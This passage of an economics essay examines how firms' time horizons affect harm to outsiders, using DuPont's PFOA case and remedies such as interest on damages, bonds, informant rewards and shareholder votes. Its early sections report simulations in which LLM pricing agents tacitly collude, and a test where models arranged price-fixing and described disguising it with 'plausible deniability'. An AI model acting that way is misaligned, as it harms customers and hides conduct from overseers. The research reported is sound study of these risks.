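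*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer then found that language models also kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. According to Keppo and colleagues, the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

### What happens when the sellers' horizons differ

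Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' patience. Their sellers ran on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and each product cost $1 to supply. Sellers who ignored the future should in theory charge about $1.47, and two sellers who wanted the highest possible joint profit should charge about $1.92. They saw their own sales and one another's past prices, but had no information about how customers would respond. These are the average prices over ten runs:

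| Sellers | Price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | +22% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | +3% |

Lengthening the planning horizon in two sellers' instructions, with nothing else changed, raised prices from competitive levels to 22% above them. In this market, customers are therefore better off with short-sighted companies. They also pay less when only one of the two sellers is patient than when both are, so it helps them if competitors plan over different periods.

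Five patient sellers failed to keep prices high, even though a weight of 0.95 would be enough for 20 sellers under the simple formula. The formula doesn't quite fit this experiment, because a seller who charges a little more keeps some of its customers. The sellers were patient enough, but with so many of them they had trouble settling on a price. The increase also fell, from 22% to 7%, when only one of two patient sellers could see the other's past prices.

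Patience had a larger effect with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and higher than the price that would have maximized their combined profit. Two short-sighted sellers charged about $1.05, barely more than the product cost them. Telling the patient pair not to collude brought their price down to $1.04. That instruction is very easy to give, but Keppo and colleagues point out that companies may have no incentive to use it and regulators might not be able to check whether they do.

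The prices AI agents set can also depend on what information they receive and how often they update their plans. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw everyone's full price history and set a new price each period could keep prices high against agents of the same kind. Agents that worked from a summary of their own profits and updated their plans less often moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

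All of these results come from simulated markets. Automated pricing is common, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that it is widespread among Amazon sellers. Keppo and colleagues say that companies started using language models to set prices too recently for much public data to exist. The best field evidence concerns older software at German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose only if all local competitors adopted it. This is consistent with the software helping sellers avoid competition, but it doesn't show what part patience played.

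### Would AI make harm cheaper to prevent or easier to hide?

Nobody has yet measured whether AI-driven firms do more or less harm to third parties, so the arguments on each side are mostly conjecture. AI might help by making prevention cheaper, for example by finding a safer chemical or predicting which pipe will leak. In the running example, a patient company treats a 10% chance of paying the penalty of 40 as a cost of 2.7 today, and an impatient one treats it as 0.6, so neither spends 6 to prevent the harm. If AI cut the cost of prevention to 2, the patient company would prevent the harm but the impatient one still wouldn't, so a longer horizon would help where it previously made no difference.

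AI might also find harms earlier. A system that compared emissions from DuPont's factory with local medical records might have linked PFOA to disease long before a panel of scientists did in 2012. But DuPont already had worrying evidence by 1984, and its executives later put off a study that would have produced more. A company with AI could likewise decide not to run an analysis because it fears the result.

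Better estimates of the chance of getting caught could reduce harm to society or increase it. Suppose the patient company has ten plants like the one in the example. Prevention costs 6 at each plant, and saves the company money if the chance of getting caught there is above about 22%. If the company knows only that the average chance is 25%, it prevents the harm at all ten plants. If an AI system shows that the chance is 45% at five of them and 5% at the other five, the company stops prevention at the second five, and society suffers five more harms of 100 each.

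If the average is 15%, the same kind of information reduces harm. A company that knows only the average does nothing at any plant, but once it learns that the chance is 25% at five plants and 5% at the rest, it prevents the harm at those five. More precise forecasts therefore help the public where companies are currently careless, and hurt it where companies are careful because they aren't sure what they can get away with. Meta already did a rough version of this when it concentrated its efforts against scam ads on countries where it expected regulators to act.

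An AI system that can read every statute and court ruling could also look for legal ways to avoid a penalty. It might work out which subsidiary should own a dangerous plant, or which court is most likely to accept a bankruptcy like Bestwall's. Companies already pay lawyers to do this, so AI would mainly make it cheaper and available to smaller companies.

### Records that a court can read

The case against DuPont depended on emails that one of its lawyers hadn't realized the company was keeping. AI agents may leave a much fuller record, because they often write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can be more explicit than what prosecutors usually find in executives' emails. In one of Andon Labs' tests, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later wrote that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability." Opus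 4.8 called its own arrangement with two rivals collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

This makes an AI-driven firm easier to hold to account only if the records survive and a court can obtain them. A company could delete its agents' reasoning every night unless the law required the company to keep it, much as DuPont called in copies of a memo for shredding. The reasoning may also be a poor guide to why an agent acted. Keppo and colleagues treat their sellers' written explanations as only suggestive of how the model reached its price. Tacit collusion is a particular problem because two agents that only watch each other's prices may never write anything that looks like an agreement.

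Lawyers and journalists can use AI as well. Robert Bilott had to notice one obscure chemical in tens of thousands of pages. A language model could search the same pages in an afternoon for every substance that DuPont had tested on animals. Cheaper searches should allow some lawsuits that would once have cost too much. But these searches won't help if the company never has to hand over the documents, and the company's lawyers can use the same tools to fight the case.

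Regulators have gone furthest with methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites. Analysts at the UN Environment Programme use AI to help search satellite images for large leaks, then alert the governments and companies responsible. An oil company can't keep a leak secret if a satellite can see it, so it loses the advantage DuPont had. By late 2025 the program had sent about 3,500 alerts. Only about 12% had received a response, up from 1% a year earlier.

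A satellite image of a gas leak makes a company more likely to pay only if somebody acts on it. A company with a good forecasting system would check how often such alerts led to fines. If they almost never did, the company would have little more reason to fix the leak than before the satellite was launched, though it might still fix it to sell the gas it was losing.

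## What would reduce harm more than a longer horizon?

A satellite that spots gas leaks makes an oil company more likely to be caught. Governments can also raise penalties or impose them sooner, and investors or lawmakers can try to make companies take harm to other people into account even when it doesn't affect profits.

In the running example, a company can spend 6 now to prevent a harm of 100 in twenty years. If it doesn't, it has a 10% chance of paying a penalty of 40 at that point. The table shows what it would weigh against the 6, in today's money, after each change:

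| | At 10% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Penalty three times as large | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Penalty three times as likely | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Penalty after five years instead of twenty | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Company counts a tenth of the harm to others | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| Penalty three times as likely and after five years | 7.5 | 10.9 |

The patient company spends the 6 to prevent the harm if the penalty is larger or likelier, or if the company counts a tenth of the harm in its decision. No single change is enough for the impatient company. Bringing the penalty forward quadruples its weight for the impatient company but increases it by only about a third for the patient one. Both companies prevent the harm if the penalty is both likelier and sooner.

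### Why a bigger fine can lead to more concealment

Raising the penalty is the most common proposal, but Shapira and Zingales think it would do little about the main problem in DuPont's case, which was that outsiders didn't know about the chemical. It might even make that problem worse.

Suppose the patient company could prevent a harm for 20, or spend 10 on hiding it, which would cut its chance of getting caught from 30% to 5%. Its total expected cost, at a discount rate of 2%, would be:

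| Penalty in twenty years | Do nothing | Hide the harm | Prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 20 |
| 80 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 20 |
| 400 | 80.8 | 23.5 | 20 |

With a penalty of 40, the company does nothing. Doubling the penalty to 80 makes it hide the harm, so the victims suffer just as much and are less likely to find out why. Prevention becomes the cheapest choice only when the penalty passes about 300, and a company with assets of 200 could not pay that much.

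Juries don't usually set penalties with deterrence in mind either. When a jury had to decide how much to punish DuPont, the plaintiffs' only expert on that question testified about how much money the company made per minute.

### Making secrets harder to keep

Shapira and Zingales would rather pay insiders to report pollution. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue in its name and keep at least 15% of what the company pays. Under a similar rule for pollution, DuPont employees who reported the company would have received at least $100 million from the $670 million settlement alone. The Justice Department extended its rewards to more kinds of corporate crime in August 2024, but not to pollution.

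Scores of people inside DuPont knew about PFOA. If twenty of them each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18%, close to the 19% at which the incinerator became worthwhile. None of them went to the regulator. DuPont was the main employer in the area, and one employee later said he hadn't been willing to go against the paycheck that supported his family. At 3M, one person did report concerns, and the announcement that followed helped Robert Bilott identify the chemical.

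Rewarding informants doesn't help if regulators ignore their reports, so Shapira and Zingales would let informants sue directly where an industry has too much influence over its regulator. Companies could respond by telling fewer employees about a danger, but that would also make the danger harder to manage.

The people at the top may not know either. None of the internal documents shows DuPont's directors or chief executives actively involved in decisions about PFOA. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to set up a system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law, and to act on its warnings. For years shareholders who sued over this duty almost always lost, but the courts have recently become stricter. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents. Courts can also treat missing records about a central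 risk as evidence against the directors, so it has become harder for directors to defend themselves by saying they didn't know.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company documents in 2025, which makes these suits harder to bring. The duty is also mainly about obeying the law, so it may do little about a harm that no law yet forbids.

Settlements can hide what a lawsuit has uncovered. A company will often pay extra for silence, and the victim who accepts the money has no reason to think about people near the company's other plants. Shapira and Zingales propose a tax on settlements with secrecy clauses, with exemptions where someone has a legitimate need for privacy. Some scholars reply that secrecy can help deterrence, because a shrewd victim can demand as much as the company would lose if everyone found out. But the victim would need to know how many other victims there are, and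 the Tennants had no way of knowing that when their cattle died.

### Interest from the date of the harm

According to Shapira and Zingales, if DuPont had paid its sanctions ten years sooner, their value in 1984 would have been $255 million instead of $100 million, and the break-even probability would have dropped from 19% to 7.4%. (For twenty years sooner they give $746 million, but a discount rate of 9.8% gives about $649 million.)

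Courts can get much the same effect without being any faster, by adding interest to damages. If a company owes F and interest builds up at a rate i for the T years until it pays, the bill is worth

F × (1 + i)^T / (1 + r)^T

today. When i equals the company's discount rate r, the two powers cancel and the bill is worth F, however long the case takes. For example, if a company does harm this year and a court orders it to pay 40 twenty years later, the bill looks like this:

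| Interest on damages | Owed in twenty years | Worth today at 10% | Worth today at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5.9 | 26.9 |
| 5%, not compounded | 80 | 11.9 | 53.8 |
| 5%, compounded | 106 | 15.8 | 71.4 |
| 10%, compounded | 269 | 40 | 181 |

If the penalty grows at 10% compound interest, the impatient company gives it as much weight as if it were due today. The patient company would want to pay as soon as possible, because the penalty grows faster than the rate at which the company discounts future costs.

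American courts rarely go that far. Most states cap the interest, and most courts don't compound it. Under the state law that applied to the personal lawsuits against DuPont, victims could get interest only if they showed that they had tried to settle and that the company had never considered settling, which is almost impossible to show. Shapira and Zingales would relax such conditions and compound the interest, perhaps at the company's borrowing rate.

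Charging a company interest on damages at its own discount rate makes up for the delay between injury and payment, but not for a low chance of getting caught or the years between exposure and injury. A neighbor exposed in 1984 who fell ill in 2000 would at best receive interest from 2000. Society also discounts harm over the years before the injury, though usually at a lower rate than a company does.

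### Insurance and bonds

Interest on damages doesn't help victims if the company has spent the money by the time they win their case. With compulsory insurance, an insurer can pay them instead.

Suppose the chance of paying the penalty of 40 is 30%, and an insurer charges an extra 0.4 a year for twenty years unless the company prevents the harm. Those premiums roughly cover the insurer's expected payout if it earns 4% on them. The impatient company values them at 3.4 today, nearly twice the 1.8 it would set against the penalty, but still too little to make it spend 6 on prevention. Insurers also can't charge for a danger they don't know about, and in the 1980s American insurers largely stopped covering gradual pollution in ordinary business policies.

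A bond is money that a company sets aside before it starts and gets back if it leaves no damage. American coal companies generally have to post one before opening a surface mine, and they recover it by restoring the land. This shifts the burden of proof from the victims, who would have to show harm in a lawsuit, to the company, which has to show that it did the work. But a distant refund gives an impatient company little incentive. At a discount rate of 10%, getting 40 back in twenty years is worth only 5.9 today, so returning the money in stages as the work gets done should be more effective.

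Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that after Texas required oil and gas producers to buy a bond or similar guarantee, small producers did much less environmental damage and some left the business. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production. But the guarantee has to have money behind it. Regulators let some of the biggest American coal companies merely promise to pay for restoring the land, and by 2016 several had gone bankrupt with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding.

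### Would shareholders vote to prevent the harm?

All of these measures work even if a company cares only about its own costs. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) argues that many shareholders want companies to consider harm to others too. A shareholder who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage may want the companies she invests in to do the same.

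The usual reply is the economist Milton Friedman's argument that companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes if they wish, which works for charity but not well for pollution. A shareholder can donate as easily as the company can, but a larger dividend doesn't let them remove PFOA that the company could have kept out of a river.

Hart and Zingales write λ (lambda) for the weight a shareholder gives to other people's losses. She votes to prevent a harm if

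λ > profit given up / harm prevented

In the running example, that weight is 5% at a discount rate of 2% and 36% at a rate of 10%, the same as the company itself would need. This remedy therefore works much better when shareholders are patient.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, are more optimistic about voting. If a million equal shareholders vote on a $10 million cleanup that would prevent $30 million of damage, the cleanup costs each of them $10. In the 2017 version, each feels responsible only for her $30 share of the damage, so she supports the cleanup only if she gives harm to others more than a third of the weight she gives her own money. In the 2022 version, she compares her $10 with the full $20 million that society gains, so a weight of one in a million is enough. Voting therefore leads the company to the right choice if most investors care even slightly,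 but achieves nothing if most don't care at all.

Selling shares usually reduces harm less than voting them does. Investors who care only about money buy the shares at a slightly lower price, so the sale has little effect on the company. Broccardo and colleagues find that selling can't fully solve the problem unless everyone cares a good deal about the harm, although it works better than voting when most investors are selfish.

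Actual votes suggest that the optimistic version is too optimistic. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority at American companies rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in 2021, but support has since fallen a long way. The votes are an imperfect measure of what shareholders want, because most are advisory and fund managers cast many of them without asking the investors they represent.

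Shapira and Zingales doubt that a shareholder vote would have stopped DuPont in 1984, even though Zingales helped develop the idea. One large shareholder had too much money at stake, and the executives probably wouldn't have told the other shareholders what they knew about PFOA.

### Investors who own the whole market

Roe doubts that index funds bear enough of the harm from pollution to restrain polluters, but the largest funds might, even if their investors care only about money. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) gives the example of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forcing Chevron and ExxonMobil to cut their emissions by 40%. If each company's shares fell by 20%, BlackRock's holdings in them would lose $6.3 billion. But the cuts would prevent an estimated $9.7 billion of damage across the rest of its portfolio, based on a climate model with a discount rate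 of 7%.

Condon calls this an oversimplification, and the result could easily reverse. BlackRock would lose money if other producers replaced more than about 35% of the avoided emissions. A lower discount rate would make the cut more attractive, because most climate damage is far in the future.

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, shares Roe's doubt and adds that most of the companies responsible for emissions are private or have a controlling owner. A manager like BlackRock also runs dozens of funds with conflicting interests, and investors in an energy fund would lose from the cut. *Controlling Externalities* adds that controlling shareholders are common among the largest energy, car and technology companies. Zuckerberg, for instance, holds most of the votes at Meta. Gosling (2025), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, questions whether limiting warming to 1.5°C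 would maximize the value of such a portfolio.

José Azar and colleagues (2021) found that companies in which the three biggest index fund managers held larger stakes tended to cut their carbon emissions afterwards. The managers may have caused the cuts, or these companies may have differed in other ways. In 2021 all three managers supported at least some of the candidates that Engine No. 1, a small activist fund, nominated for ExxonMobil's board. Three of the candidates won seats, but ExxonMobil went on expanding its oil production.

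Investors who own shares across the whole market may also gain when competitors produce less and charge more. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. The firms deny it. Cutting coal output reduces pollution whatever the motive, but customers pay higher prices, as they did with the patient pricing agents.

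### Can executives be trusted to count the harm?

Since 2010, most American states have allowed companies to become benefit corporations, whose directors must consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm both use Delaware's version. But usually only shareholders can sue directors who neglect this duty, so people the company harms gain no new legal claim. An early study by the law professor Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten benefit corporations had published the reports the law required. There is little good evidence on whether benefit corporations do less harm, and the companies that chose the form probably cared more about society to begin with.

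Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita are skeptical of relying on executives' goodwill. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they looked at a 2019 statement in which the heads of more than 180 big American companies promised to deliver value to everyone with a stake in the business. Of the 48 companies that told them who had approved the statement, only one said its board had. With Kobi Kastiel, they later studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms, in states whose laws let directors consider workers and communities. The directors bargained for shareholders and often for themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else.

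Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that such promises make lawmakers less willing to regulate. Their objection is weaker against Hart and Zingales's proposal to let shareholders decide which harms to count, because executives then couldn't use a good cause to justify serving their own interests.

### What remains of the European directive

The European Union went further and made concern for outsiders a legal duty. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which grew out of the policy work that Roe criticized, requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains, and to act on what they find. It became law in May 2024. Nine months later the European Commission proposed to weaken it, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026).

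In April 2025 governments postponed the first deadlines by a year (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2025). A larger revision in February 2026 raised the threshold for the duty from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The European Union argued that the rules were a heavy burden and that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers. The revision also deleted the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, according to *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026).

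The revision matters most for what a company expects to pay. CDX's *EU Council Adopts Final Omnibus I Package* (2026) reports that fines can't exceed 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €45 million for a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion. The original directive also required member states to let victims sue, but the revision removed that requirement. Without lawsuits, the most that company would have to pay under the directive is €45 million, whether it expects to do €50 million of harm or €500 million. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that national governments should let victims sue anyway.

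The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU blames the Commission's consultation process. Large companies and those linked to American interests were over-represented in the Commission's closed-door meetings, according to *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026). Companies kept lobbying after the directive had passed, and won. Most of the directive's duties now apply from July 26, 2029, according to *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (EAPIL, 2026), so nobody can yet measure whether they reduce harm.

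### Measures that work on an impatient company

Larger damages, rewards for informants, bonds and shareholder votes all have more effect on a company that looks far ahead, because they mostly change what it expects to pay or prevent years from now. Interest on damages partly makes up for a company's short horizon. A cost that the company bears while it is polluting works even if the company hardly looks ahead.

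DuPont's plant put 16,000 pounds of PFOA into the air each year. A Pigouvian tax of $125 a pound would have cost the company $2 million a year. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, so if it had destroyed nearly all of those emissions, it would have paid for itself in about a year. DuPont would then have had reason to buy it at any of the discount rates considered so far, even if the company had been certain nobody would ever sue.

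A government can tax or ban only what it knows about, and in 1984 regulators knew very little about PFOA. Shapira and Zingales therefore suggest reversing the burden of proof for persistent chemicals, which never break down. A company would have to show that such a chemical is safe before using it, and would have to stop production if it later discovered that a chemical was persistent. This would delay some useful products, but a mistake with a persistent chemical is permanent. Europe regulates chemicals more cautiously than the United States, but its regulators listed PFOA as a persistent pollutant only in 2017, four years after DuPont stopped using it.
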